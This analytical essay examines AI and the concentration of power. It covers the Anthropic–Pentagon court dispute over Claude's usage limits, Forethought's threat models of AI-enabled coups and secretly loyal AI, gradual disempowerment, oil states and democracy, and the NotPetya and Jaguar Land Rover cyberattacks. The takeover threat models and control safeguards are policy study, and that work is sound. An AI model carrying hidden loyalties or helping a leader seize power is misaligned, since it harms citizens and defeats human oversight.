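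However, refusing a contract term is different from commanding an army. The department was free to use another company, and Hegseth said it had many to choose from. The objection is strongest when a military depends on one supplier it can't replace. Having several suppliers would solve much of that problem without forcing any of them to accept every use.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. Otherwise the department would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On the 27th President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military.

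Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it, and had given it no chance to respond first. She found no evidence that Anthropic could access Claude once the military had installed it. She noted that the government had threatened to declare the company essential to national security only days before calling it a danger. Her order struck down the designation under one of the laws, along with the wider bans, but left the department free to choose its suppliers.

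On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the two courts' rulings don't contradict each other because the laws differ. The law in the California case concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. The majority in Washington decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation. It saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

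The majority also took seriously the fear that an overly restricted model could shut down and make a military operation fail, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that is open about the limits it enforces does not pose the kind of risk that lets the government blacklist it, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

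Neither case is over. The government's appeal against an earlier order by Lin was still open in October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*). In Washington, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear its case, and the government opposed this on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it for Pentagon work, but other federal agencies may still use it.

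The dispute tested one of Forethought's proposed safeguards, although it was about contracts and speech and neither court was dealing with an attempted coup. Forethought argued that contract terms would be useful because a government can't change them on its own. The Pentagon couldn't rewrite Anthropic's terms, but it could punish the company and turn to others. If a plan needs only one willing military unit out of 20, one unit's refusal does little to stop it. Similarly, one company's refusal protects the public only if the other companies have similar limits, or if the law imposes them on everyone.

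### AI surveillance and protest

The crowd outside the Assembly helped stop Yoon, so it matters whether surveillance could keep such crowds away. The best evidence comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compares local governments' purchases of facial recognition technology with records of unrest. It finds that governments bought more of the technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest.

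A simple comparison could be misleading, since officials who buy cameras after a protest may also hire more police or give in to some of the protesters' demands. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects whether people gather but which officials can't control. Good weather normally makes protests more likely, but it had a weaker effect in places that had already bought more facial recognition for the police, which suggests that the technology itself was discouraging people. The companies that won the contracts also later produced more new software, for commercial customers as well as the state, so repression and innovation could reinforce each other.

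This work is careful, but it covers one autocracy, where protesters can expect the authorities to punish them later. The crowd in Seoul gathered within a couple of hours, in a country with independent courts. Cameras can't physically stop protesters. They deter people mainly through the threat of later punishment, which a protester who expects the coup to fail has little reason to fear. Surveillance would probably deter people most once a coup looked likely to succeed. It might help a leader more in the months beforehand, by identifying protest organisers and the officers most likely to refuse orders.

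### How soon it could happen

Robot armies still seem a long way off, which is a good reason to doubt that anyone could carry out a fully automated coup soon. Forethought accepts that its scenarios need AI far beyond what existed in 2025, though it considers such AI plausible within five or ten years. But leaders could weaken a democracy without robots. If AI handled surveillance, propaganda and legal planning, a leader could need the cooperation of fewer people. Soldiers would still be a check, but a leader who needed fewer of them could choose them more carefully.

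Armies also value reliability. Generals don't want weapons that might turn on their own government, and they test equipment for years before depending on it. Forethought agrees that armies will be cautious, but expects a war or an arms race to pressure them to hurry.

An army that insists on reliable AI could also end up with AI that would attack parliament if ordered to. Citizens would consider a military AI reliable if it refused such an order, but to a commander in battle, reliable means carrying out orders without objecting. The Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic was largely that built-in limits made Claude unreliable in the commander's sense.

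Another objection is that rivals have AI too. Several companies make leading models, and opposition parties, courts and journalists can use many of them. An AI system that helps a president find a legal loophole can also help the opposition close it. Forethought agrees that a takeover would be hard if everyone had similar abilities, and its argument for exclusive access depends on one project getting far ahead of the others. This seems to be the strongest objection for now. It is weaker against singular loyalty, because a better chatbot would not help the opposition stop armed drones that obey the president unless somebody who controlled force was willing to listen to the opposition.

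### Which safeguards could work

Forethought's first proposal is that AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help with coups. But it is difficult to decide what the law requires during a crisis. South Korean presidents have the power to declare martial law. Some military lawyers judged the orders illegal on the night of the declaration, but the Constitutional Court took four months to rule and the criminal court took more than fourteen. A military AI system would have had minutes to decide, and the president's office would probably have sent it a confident legal memo with instructions to proceed.

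Narrower rules would be easier to apply. An AI system could refuse to block a legislature from meeting or to detain its members, whatever legal argument came with the order. Forethought tentatively suggests banning fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any uprising. Such rules would sometimes be wrong, for example if armed attackers were hiding in a crowd. But a president with a good reason could still send people, who could judge the situation themselves.

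Another proposal is to divide control so that no one person can command enough autonomous weapons to carry out a coup. Orders to large groups of machines could require approval from several officers, and a court could veto unlawful ones. This would restore some of the independence that human soldiers naturally have. It would also slow the response to a real attack, so armies would be likely to resist it or ask for emergency exceptions, which a leader planning a self-coup would use.

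Buying AI from several suppliers makes a coup harder if it needs every unit, but easier if it needs only one. Suppose four independent suppliers each provide the AI for five of the 20 units. If each supplier's AI obeys with probability 0.9, a plan that needs all the units has a 66 per cent chance, down from 90 per cent with a single supplier. If each obeys with probability 0.1, a plan that needs only one willing unit has a 34 per cent chance, up from 10 per cent, because the leader has four different systems to try. Using several suppliers is therefore a good protection only if no single supplier's machines could carry out the coup alone. Forethought also recommends this.

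Independent auditors should check AI models for secret loyalties, and they need to see the training data and code as well as the finished model. Forethought also suggests a simple off-switch for autonomous weapons that doesn't depend on the AI's judgment. This would help if a hidden loyalty appeared without warning. But whoever held the switch could also disarm the country, which is close to what the Pentagon feared Anthropic might do. Control of the switch would therefore need to be shared among several holders, as would control of the weapons.

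A determined leader could remove many of these protections. Forethought replies that some leaders would attempt a coup only if an easy opportunity came up, so even removable safeguards could prevent some attempts. Removing one would also take time and might alert people. This argument is plausible but depends on other institutions being willing to object, and the treatment of Anthropic shows that objecting can be expensive. A defence bill before Congress in July 2026 would have stopped the Pentagon from labelling an American company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026). Such a law would protect suppliers who refuse, but it wouldn't settle which uses of AI should be off limits to the armed forces. Legislators have a better claim to decide that than a company or a defence secretary.

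## Oil states and what happens when rulers need citizens less

Soldiers can stop a self-coup in one night by refusing orders. Citizens have a slower form of leverage, even when nobody is threatening a coup, because the state needs their taxes and work. Some researchers think AI could remove this leverage. No country has reached that point, but oil revenue has already freed some governments from depending on taxpayers, and political scientists have spent decades measuring the effects.

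### The bargaining-power argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Rulers grant rights, and leave them in place, partly because they need citizens to pay taxes, do the work and serve as soldiers.
2. AI that outperforms the best human experts at most tasks, together with capable robots, could give a state income, labour and armed force without most of its citizens.
3. The pressure on rulers to leave those rights in place would therefore weaken.

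The conclusion is about pressure only. Rulers might still respect rights out of principle or habit, or because a court made them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the broadest version of the argument. It argues that people keep institutions working for them in two ways. One is deliberate, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The other is automatic, because a firm that needs workers and an army that needs recruits must keep enough people healthy and cooperative, whatever their leaders think of them. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the automatic way has done more than anyone realises, because nobody has seen a society without it.

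They also argue that economic, cultural and political losses would reinforce one another. Suppose insurance companies replace most of their staff with AI. The former staff have less money to spend or donate and can no longer strike. The companies make higher profits and can use some of them to lobby against rules that would slow automation, much as tobacco companies lobbied and advertised for decades.

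AI could also change culture. Even harmful ideologies have needed human followers, so a movement that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems that write and spread ideas could keep such a movement going. People who get most of their news and company from AI might also find it harder to organise, which would leave them in a weaker position when the next industry automated. If only one country held back from automating, it would risk falling behind its rivals.

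Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in humanity permanently losing control of its future, and perhaps in extinction. Each link is plausible, but the outcome depends on how strong the links are, which they don't estimate. If each loss of influence causes another half as large, the total levels off at twice the first loss. It grows without limit only if each loss causes another at least as large.

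Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, is more concerned with the people who would own the AI. Rich and poor have always needed each other to some extent. Even feudal lords needed others to grow their food, and factory owners wanted literate, healthy workers. Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, describes a tail risk (an unlikely but terrible outcome) in which a family owns enough AI and robots to need hardly anyone. It could convert its car factory to make robots, and use them to farm its land and run its household. It would then sell nothing and employ nobody, so the state would have few transactions to tax.

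Cheap AI that anyone can run would reduce the power of the leading AI companies, as Carvalho accepts. But it wouldn't restore the need for workers, so this part of the argument doesn't depend on a monopoly.

### Why rulers extended the vote

Most Western countries gave many more people the vote in the nineteenth century, even though those in power had reason to expect that new voters would want some of their money. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that elites did this to prevent revolution.

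In their explanation, the rich could respond to a threatened revolt by offering the poor money while keeping their own monopoly on power. But the poor know that the rich can stop paying once the crowd goes home, so they have little reason to accept the offer. Giving them the vote is more convincing because it lets them demand the money later, when the threat of revolt has passed.

This supports the bargaining-power argument but puts the emphasis on ordinary people's power to cause serious trouble. Being needed at work was only one source of that power. Carvalho connects the two by pointing out that unrest in an industrial country also stopped production. Automated factories would keep running during a riot, and AI surveillance could make the riot less likely.

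Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues later found that democracy doesn't uniformly reduce inequality after tax, which is some evidence against the redistribution part of the argument. If the vote was a promise of redistribution, it was often a weak one. People may also have wanted the vote for other reasons, such as dignity or protection from arbitrary arrest.

Mass armies gave rulers another reason to make concessions. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the work of the sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that states that needed motivated soldiers from the general population had an incentive to educate them and give them political rights. Britain linked the vote to service in 1918, when it enfranchised almost all men over 21 and lowered the age to 19 for those who had served in the war. But Prussia and the Soviet Union raised enormous conscript armies without becoming democracies, and New Zealand gave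 women the vote in 1893 without needing them as soldiers. Military service seems to have helped people who were already demanding rights, but it wasn't enough by itself.

### What oil did to democracy

Oil is a better test of whether rulers concede rights because they need taxpayers, since oil production varies so much between countries and takes fairly few workers. If the idea is right, states that get much of their revenue from oil rather than taxes should be less democratic than others.

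*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) tested whether oil wealth makes states less democratic, using data from 113 states between 1971 and 1997. It measured oil wealth as fuel exports' share of GDP and scored democracy from 0 to 10. Its statistical model predicted each country's democracy score from its oil wealth five years earlier. The model also accounted for the country's earlier democracy score, its income, its Muslim population and whether it belonged to the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries.

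A one-standard-deviation rise in oil wealth, roughly a typical difference between the countries, was associated with a 0.49-point fall in a country's democracy score. A state as reliant on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria in 1995, when fuel exports were about 45 per cent of GDP, would have lost about 1.5 points.

Other minerals had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports did not. This fits the bargaining explanation well. Farming employs many people, and most of the income goes to them or to private firms, while mines and oil wells employ few people and pay the state.

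The evidence on taxes is weaker. Governments that raised more of their revenue from taxes on goods, incomes and profits were more democratic, as the argument predicts. But adding taxes to the model reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17 per cent, and the link between taxes and democracy faded within two or three years. Oil also paid for patronage and larger military budgets. A government with money to buy off its opponents, or to arm itself against them, may matter more than one that doesn't need taxpayers. (AI could supply both the money and the force, so this is not much comfort.)

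A bigger problem is that oil states differ from other states in many ways besides oil. Researchers often address this with country fixed effects, which remove every permanent difference between countries and leave only changes within each country over time. Ross reports in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he tried this.

*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) challenges the claim that oil wealth undermines democracy. It uses data going back to 1800 and applies fixed effects throughout. In its main model, which covers 163 countries up to 2006, higher oil income was associated, if anything, with slightly better democracy scores. Among 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, democracy tended to fall as resource wealth rose in only eight. It tended to rise in 19, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

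Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied using the same data. This is the same Ross, so he was not a neutral party. They pointed out that almost no oil was produced for most of those two centuries. No country produced as much as $100 of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Foreign companies also kept much of the profit until a wave of nationalisations in the 1970s. According to one study they cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. Data from years when governments received little oil money can't test a theory about governments made rich by oil.

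When Andersen and Ross allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980, the result reversed. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of those with it. The comparison of the 53 countries did not show this because it included only countries with resources. Many of them became more democratic, but countries without oil were doing so faster.

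The estimated size of the effect depends heavily on when the change is assumed to have happened. With 1980 as the turning point, Andersen and Ross estimate that a rise of one standard deviation in oil income, about $2,600 per person, lowered democracy by one point out of 100 over five years. With 1984 as the turning point, the estimate is 4.7 points. They also estimate that oil explains only about 3 per cent of the changes in democracy within oil-producing countries after 1984.

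Later work hasn't settled the dispute. Lall statistically filled in missing data and got results that supported Andersen and Ross. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, tried several measures of democracy and found no robust long-run effect. Oil has probably helped dictatorships survive since about 1980, but the average effect looks modest, and a country's other circumstances matter far more.

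Andersen and Ross say that other studies find oil keeps autocracies from becoming democratic but has no effect, on average, on existing democracies. The fear about AI is mostly that existing democracies will become less democratic, and the oil evidence is fairly reassuring about that.

### Norway and Kuwait

Norway is the obvious example of a country that stayed democratic after finding oil. Its parliament won control over the government in 1884, and all adults could vote by 1913. When companies found the first major oil field in Norwegian waters in 1969, the country already had parties, unions, a free press and a tax office, all of which could argue over the money.

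Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78 per cent and saves most of the proceeds in a national fund. Under its budget rule, governments should on average spend only the fund's expected return, now put at 3 per cent a year. Norwegians also still pay high taxes, so the state has a reason to care whether they have jobs, and they have a reason to complain about how it spends their money.

Before Kuwait had oil, its ruling family depended on merchants, whose trade helped to pay for the government. Kuwait began exporting oil in 1946, fifteen years before independence. Ross cites research by the political scientist Jill Crystal, who found that oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to the merchants. Kuwait has had an elected parliament since 1963, and at times a lively one, but its emirs have suspended it several times, most recently in 2024.

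Kuwait is also closer than most oil states to the world Carvalho worries about. Its citizens pay no income tax, and foreigners, who can't vote, make up most of the population and do most of the work in private firms. The state therefore gets its income and much of its labour from elsewhere. Most Kuwaitis with jobs work for the government, and the state provides free health care and education, so citizens have lost much more bargaining power than comfort. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder version of their scenario, relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but have less and less say.

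The order probably doesn't explain everything. Fuel exports were 46 per cent of Kuwait's GDP in 1995 and only 13 per cent of Norway's, so Norway's government never needed its citizens as little as Kuwait's did. Norway was also richer to begin with. In Ross's model, a $10 billion oil find in a country of 20 million people lowers the democracy score by 0.93 points if average income is $800 a year, but by only 0.16 points if it is $8,000.

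Being a democracy before an oil boom does not guarantee that a country will remain one. Venezuela became a democracy in 1958, long before it nationalised its oil in 1976, and in 1995 it relied on fuel exports only a little more than Norway did. It still lost its democracy under Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro. Norway was also a democracy before its oil boom, but it had strong institutions and a diverse economy as well.

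In the comparisons by Andersen and Ross, the gap between oil states and other states opened around 1980 and was still there when the data ended in 2006. Superhuman AI could have a larger effect than oil, because even a rich oil state still needs people to teach, nurse, build and guard the palace. AI and robots could reduce the need for these people, including soldiers like those whose reluctance helped to save South Korea's parliament.

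### American pay, jobs and productivity

If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, the United States should be one of the first places where we see it. Three measures are relevant, though each can change for reasons other than AI.

Employees' pay and benefits make up roughly half of American gross domestic income. If AI replaced workers on a large scale, that share should fall well below its usual range. Kulveit and colleagues say labour's share has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, but they use a different measure, so the ten-point gap between the two figures is not a sudden fall.

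A fall in labour's share of income wouldn't prove that AI had replaced workers. Selling chips and computing power for the AI boom raises profits, and if profits grow faster than pay, labour's share falls even when no one loses a job. Older causes matter too. Kulveit and colleagues see labour's share as stable, but Carvalho sees a dramatic fall and blames it on companies moving factories abroad and on weaker unions.

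AI that is good at office work but poor at unloading lorries should reduce white-collar employment first. Employers could shrink their workforces quietly, by hiring fewer people rather than laying anyone off.

But a drop in office jobs would be weak evidence by itself, because higher interest rates or excessive hiring during the pandemic could also cause one. Estimating how many jobs are missing also requires assuming that an earlier trend would have continued, which nobody can check.

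Over the long run, output per hour in American businesses has grown by about 2 per cent a year. If AI let businesses produce the same amount with a tenth fewer hours of human work, output per hour would rise by 11 per cent, which would be easy to notice if it happened within a year or two.

AI could be replacing workers even if productivity grew at its ordinary rate. Carvalho describes what the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson call "so-so automation", in which machines replace people but do the work only about as well. Workers lose out, and output per hour barely changes. For now, though, the American economy plainly can't run without most of its workers.

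Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise for a while as machines take over more tasks, because people are still essential for the rest. Wages then collapse shortly before the machines can do everything. If that is right, good wages in 2026 would be weak evidence about wages in 2036. It would also make the theory hard to test in advance, which is a reason to treat it as tentative.

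### Taxes, shares and votes

Governments can tax AI and give everyone an income, and they may have to. This would replace the lost money, but it would not make governments depend on their citizens again. Suppose a government taxes wages at 30 per cent and profits at 20 per cent, and all income is one or the other.

| Share of national income paid as wages | Tax revenue, as a share of national income | Part of that revenue that comes from wages |
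|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 60% |
| 30% | 23% | 39% |
| 10% | 21% | 14% |

The government's revenue hardly falls, but the part that comes from workers shrinks to a seventh. The government could pay everyone a decent income and still have much less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that dependence on state payments would also give the government power over people. Carvalho adds that countries outside the United States face a practical difficulty, because American AI companies could move their profits to tax havens.

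Norway is the best counterexample to these worries. It taxes oil heavily, and its government still serves its citizens. But it never let oil replace its other sources of income, and a state that lived mainly on AI profits would be at greater risk.

Another proposal is for ordinary people to hold shares in the companies that own the AI. They would then receive income by right rather than as a favour from the government. This seems better than relying on benefits alone, and it would make the companies answerable to millions of owners.

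However, owning assets doesn't protect people who have no other power. Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge's point that English landowners began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Small shareholders would start from a much weaker position, and their shares would be worth something only if courts and governments were willing to enforce their rights. Acemoglu and Robinson's nineteenth-century crowd couldn't rely on promises of money for the same reason, and needed the vote to make sure they were kept.

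The most serious objection is that people in democracies already have the vote. To win an election, a politician needs a retired woman's vote as much as a software engineer's, even though she pays less tax and does no paid work. Pensioners do fairly well in most democracies. If votes alone can protect people who don't work, they might still do so when nobody works.

In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar suggests how elections could continue but matter less. If AI companies supplied most of the government's revenue, the government would have strong reasons to please them. AI might also change the economy so quickly that an election every few years came too late to affect the important decisions, and lobbying and misinformation could distort the vote. Hadshar, who also worked on Forethought's paper about coups, lists forces that could counter this. Competition could give everyone access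 to good AI, and AI could make it easier to find out what the public wants.

Elections also need people who can defend them. In *A Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson argue that a rich elite has a reason to overthrow a democracy that redistributes a lot, and more reason when inequality is high. In the past, citizens could respond with strikes and unrest. Pensioners have succeeded politically without being able to strike, but they live among millions of workers who can, so their success doesn't show what would happen if nobody could. Voters can also lose some of their control over government while elections continue. According to V-Dem, checks on the US president weakened in 2025 while elections held up.

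Evidence from oil states suggests that the vote is still a good defence of democracy. A country that already has free elections, working courts and many sources of income can receive a great deal of money from sources other than its citizens and remain a democracy. But no country has yet tried to do so when its government needed neither its citizens' money nor their work. Carvalho recommends acting before governments reach that point, by using competition policy to limit economic control and by choosing some legislators at random from the population so that money has less influence over who governs. Citizens have a better chance of winning these changes while a strike would still put pressure on the government.

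## Two cyberattacks that halted deliveries: NotPetya and Jaguar Land Rover

A strike puts pressure on a government by stopping production and deliveries. A cyberattack can stop them too, and its organisers can be in another country. In 2017 malicious software called NotPetya crippled the world's largest shipping company. In 2025 hackers forced Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), one of Britain's largest manufacturers, to stop making cars for five weeks. AI caused neither attack, but both indicate how far the damage spreads from the firm attacked and what limits it.

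### NotPetya and the server in Ghana

Russian military intelligence released NotPetya on 27 June 2017 to hurt Ukrainian businesses and foreign companies that worked with them. According to *NotPetya* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021), the attackers broke into a Ukrainian software firm whose tax program ran in about 80 per cent of the country's businesses, and hid a backdoor to customers' computers in the program's updates. NotPetya then spread from machine to machine without human help. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims could not recover their scrambled files even if they paid.

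NotPetya spread far beyond its target and even reached two Russian state energy companies. Maersk, a Danish firm with about 800 ships and 76 port terminals, had the tax program on a computer in Odesa. The firm's global network had few internal barriers, so within minutes NotPetya was disabling computers in offices and ports around the world. Maersk's IT staff had planned and budgeted for a safer network, but the work didn't count towards IT executives' pay and was never done.

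Seventeen terminals stopped, including some in the United States, India and Spain, as Reuters reported in *Global Shipping Giant Maersk Is Reeling From the Ransomware Fallout* (2017). Crane operators couldn't load or unload ships, lorries queued outside, and refrigerated containers needed emergency power to keep their contents from spoiling. The booking system also failed, and after a few days staff began keeping paper records and taking orders through WhatsApp and Gmail.

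Maersk took about two hours to disconnect its network, far too long to save it. Up to 600 people at a time then worked on rebuilding it from a centre in Britain. They found backups of most servers, but not of the domain controllers, about 150 machines that map the network and control who can use which system. The domain controllers backed up one another, which would have worked if only a few had failed, but NotPetya wiped them all at once.

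Only one of Maersk's domain controllers survived, because a power cut had disconnected the company's office in Ghana before the attack reached it. The office's internet connection was too slow to send the data, so an employee carried it to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who flew it to Britain.

*World's Biggest Shipper Back Online After Massive Cyberattack* (Smith, 2017) reports that Maersk took online bookings again after three days and reopened its key applications on 3 July. Staff rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, but full recovery took nearly two months. The company estimated its losses at $250 million to $300 million, though some staff reportedly thought this was too low. The White House estimated the total damage from NotPetya at $10 billion.

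### How the losses reached Maersk's customers

A company that can't ship its goods loses money even if its own computers work perfectly. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, measured these indirect losses. They searched company filings and news reports and identified eight listed companies that NotPetya had hit directly, including Maersk, FedEx and the drug maker Merck, which couldn't fill orders for some vaccines. The eight reported combined costs of about $1.8 billion. (If the White House was right, most of the damage fell on other victims, such as Ukrainian and unlisted organisations, or on firms that depended on them.)

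The researchers then used a commercial database of business relationships to find 233 customers and 320 suppliers of the eight companies. They compared these firms with unaffected ones of similar size in the same country and industry, using accounts from 2014 to 2018. The profits of the two groups had followed similar trends before the attack. Suppose one maker of medical equipment shipped its products with Maersk and a similar one used Evergreen, which escaped the attack. If the first firm's profits fell after June 2017 and the second's didn't, the attack is the likely explanation, since neither firm chose its shipping company based on the tax software that company used in Ukraine.

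Annual operating profit at the affected customers fell by 1.3 per cent of their assets relative to the comparison firms, or about a quarter of the profit of a typical firm in the sample. Crosignani and colleagues calculate that these customers lost $7.3 billion, four times as much as the companies that NotPetya hit directly. The version published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2023 also reports this fourfold difference.

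The multiple is uncertain because the margin of error on the fall in profits runs from about 0.1 to 2.5 per cent of assets, so the same calculation could give a loss of less than $1 billion or nearly $14 billion. The comparison firms also included competitors of the affected customers. If those competitors picked up some of the lost sales, their profits would have risen, and the gap between the two groups would overstate the loss to the whole economy.

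Customers lost less when they had alternative suppliers. Profits fell by 2.9 per cent of assets at customers with four or fewer suppliers in the same industry as the one that stopped, while those with five or more had no measurable loss. Losses were also larger when the supplier that stopped made something specialised, which is harder to buy elsewhere.

Credit then seems to have kept the damage from spreading beyond the direct customers of the firms that were hit. These customers ran down their cash and borrowed more, and those in the United States drew on credit lines that their banks had already agreed. The banks considered them riskier and charged them more, but they were no more likely than similar firms to miss payments. They didn't cut jobs or investment, and their own customers had no measurable loss of profit.

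Within six months, the affected customers had added 13 to 15 per cent more new suppliers than similar firms. The following year they became more likely to drop the supplier that had let them down. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of ordinary correction. But Crosignani and colleagues warn that a growing economy and healthy banks helped.

### Five weeks without a new car

The attackers at JLR took more time. *Probe links Russia to Jaguar hack that caused $2.5 bn hit* (Goldman, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attackers were already in the company's network in June 2025, when an unrelated hacker published signs that someone had broken in. JLR updated its software and rebuilt an ageing server that its factories relied on, but the attackers had already got past those defences. On 31 August they released ransomware designed to lock the main servers and the backups.

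JLR shut down its own systems within hours. This stopped the attackers from taking over its whole network, but it also halted factories in England, Slovakia, Brazil, China and India. Limited production restarted in early October, and output was back to normal by mid-November.

It is still unclear who ordered the attack. A hacking collective, Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, claimed responsibility, and early reports such as Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* linked the group to the attack. Five people familiar with the investigation later told Goldman and colleagues that a Russian group was responsible instead. The attackers never asked for money. Experts cited by Muncaster (2026), in *Russian Hackers Accused of Destructive Attack on Jaguar Land Rover*, also see signs of Kremlin backing in the unusual ransomware and the timing. A former British minister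 has called the attack state-sponsored, but not on the basis of an official assessment, and the government had still named nobody in October 2026, according to UNN's *Russia suspected of large-scale cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover*.

JLR buys parts from nearly 1,000 direct suppliers, which buy from thousands of others. When its orders stopped, some of these firms cut pay or laid off staff, and the owner of at least one kept it going with a loan they personally guaranteed. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a British non-profit that grades cyberattacks by their economic damage, estimated that the attack affected more than 5,000 British organisations and cost them £1.9 billion (range £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion). It said the attack appeared to be the most economically damaging cyberattack in British history.

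That estimate now looks somewhat high. The centre made it in October 2025, assuming that production would rise steadily from 8 October and return to normal in early January. JLR would then have lost the equivalent of just over six full weeks of output during the recovery. With a steady recovery by mid-November, it would have lost fewer than three. The centre estimated that JLR lost £108 million for each week without production, so the faster recovery would have saved the company about £400 million, and its suppliers would have lost less too. The true total could therefore be below the centre's range.

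The ONS, Britain's statistics office, first estimated that the economy shrank by 0.1 per cent in September 2025, and that a 28.6 per cent fall in vehicle output took 0.17 percentage points off GDP. In January 2026 it revised the fall in vehicle output to 29.5 per cent, but it now estimated that the economy had grown by 0.1 per cent that month, because other industries had done better than it first thought. Vehicle output rose by 9.6 per cent in October and 25.5 per cent in November, which left it about 3 per cent below its August level. JLR wasn't the only cause of the September fall, since makers of commercial vehicles were also reorganising their plants.

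So the attack badly hurt one industry for about two months but barely affected the national economy. Car buyers hardly noticed it either. JLR's *Statement on Cyber Incident* told customers that its dealers were still open, and Britain had its best September for new car registrations since 2020.

### The government's loan guarantee

On 28 September, four weeks into the stoppage, the British government announced that it would guarantee a bank loan to JLR of up to £1.5 billion. In *Jaguar Land Rover*, a ministerial statement to Parliament, McDonald (2025) justified the guarantee by citing the 34,000 people who work for JLR in Britain and the 120,000 jobs in its supply chain. The guarantee exceeded the usual risk limits of UK Export Finance, the state agency that provided it, so the business secretary, Peter Kyle, had to order the agency to go ahead (UK government, *Government supports Jaguar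 Land Rover through provision of a guarantee*, 2025).

The smallest suppliers needed cash most urgently, but the guarantee went to JLR, at the top of the supply chain. In a letter of 13 October 2025, Kyle explained that the agency set no conditions because it didn't know the chain well enough to tell JLR who should get the money. Parliament's Business and Trade Sub-Committee was not satisfied, and asked in its *Letter to the Secretary of State relating to Government financial support* (2025) how ministers would measure success and why they hadn't helped smaller suppliers directly. Kyle replied on 7 November that backing JLR had been faster, and that the company would decide when to draw on the loan.

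Kyle's point about speed is fair, because a government that started looking for small suppliers in the fifth week of a stoppage would reach many of them too late. A guarantee can also reassure banks and suppliers before anyone borrows. But this guarantee had no conditions or clear measure of success, so it is hard to tell how much it helped the firms at the bottom of the supply chain.

### Why customers suffered in one case and suppliers in the other

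| | Maersk, 2017 | Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped the computers | NotPetya wiped them | The company shut them down |
| Main stoppage | Days, at 17 of 76 terminals | Five weeks, at factories in five countries |
| Time to full recovery | Nearly two months | About two and a half months |
| Cost to the company | $250–300 million | About $350 million |
| Estimate of the wider damage | $10 billion, for all of NotPetya's victims | £1.6–2.1 billion, in Britain only |

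The estimates of wider damage aren't directly comparable, because NotPetya hit many companies and the attack on JLR hit one. It is more useful to compare the direction in which the losses spread.

Gofman (2020), in a discussion of *Pirates without Borders*, describes three ways a stoppage at one firm can cascade to others. The firm delivers less to its customers and orders less from its suppliers. It may also pay suppliers more slowly and be less willing to let customers pay late, which leaves both short of cash. Its computers may also infect those of its customers and suppliers.

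Maersk's customers were more vulnerable than its suppliers because customers couldn't sell goods stuck in a port. Suppliers could mostly carry on delivering or find other buyers, and Crosignani and colleagues found no significant loss among suppliers to the eight firms. At JLR, the suppliers were more vulnerable, because a firm that makes door panels for a Land Rover can't sell them to anyone else. Car buyers could wait a month or choose a different make.

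The results from 2017 therefore shouldn't reassure suppliers. The database covers mainly large listed companies, which usually have many customers, whereas a small parts maker may have only one. To stop a cascade, a government has to know whether an attack endangers the victim's customers or its suppliers. After an attack on a shipping company, it should help customers find other ships, but after an attack on a carmaker, it should get cash to suppliers.

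### What limited the damage

Maersk's chairman said that NotPetya reduced the volume the company shipped by only 20 per cent, because staff who knew how to do the job without computers handled the rest with telephones and paper forms. He had an interest in making the recovery sound impressive, but even a much larger fall would have left a good deal of trade moving.

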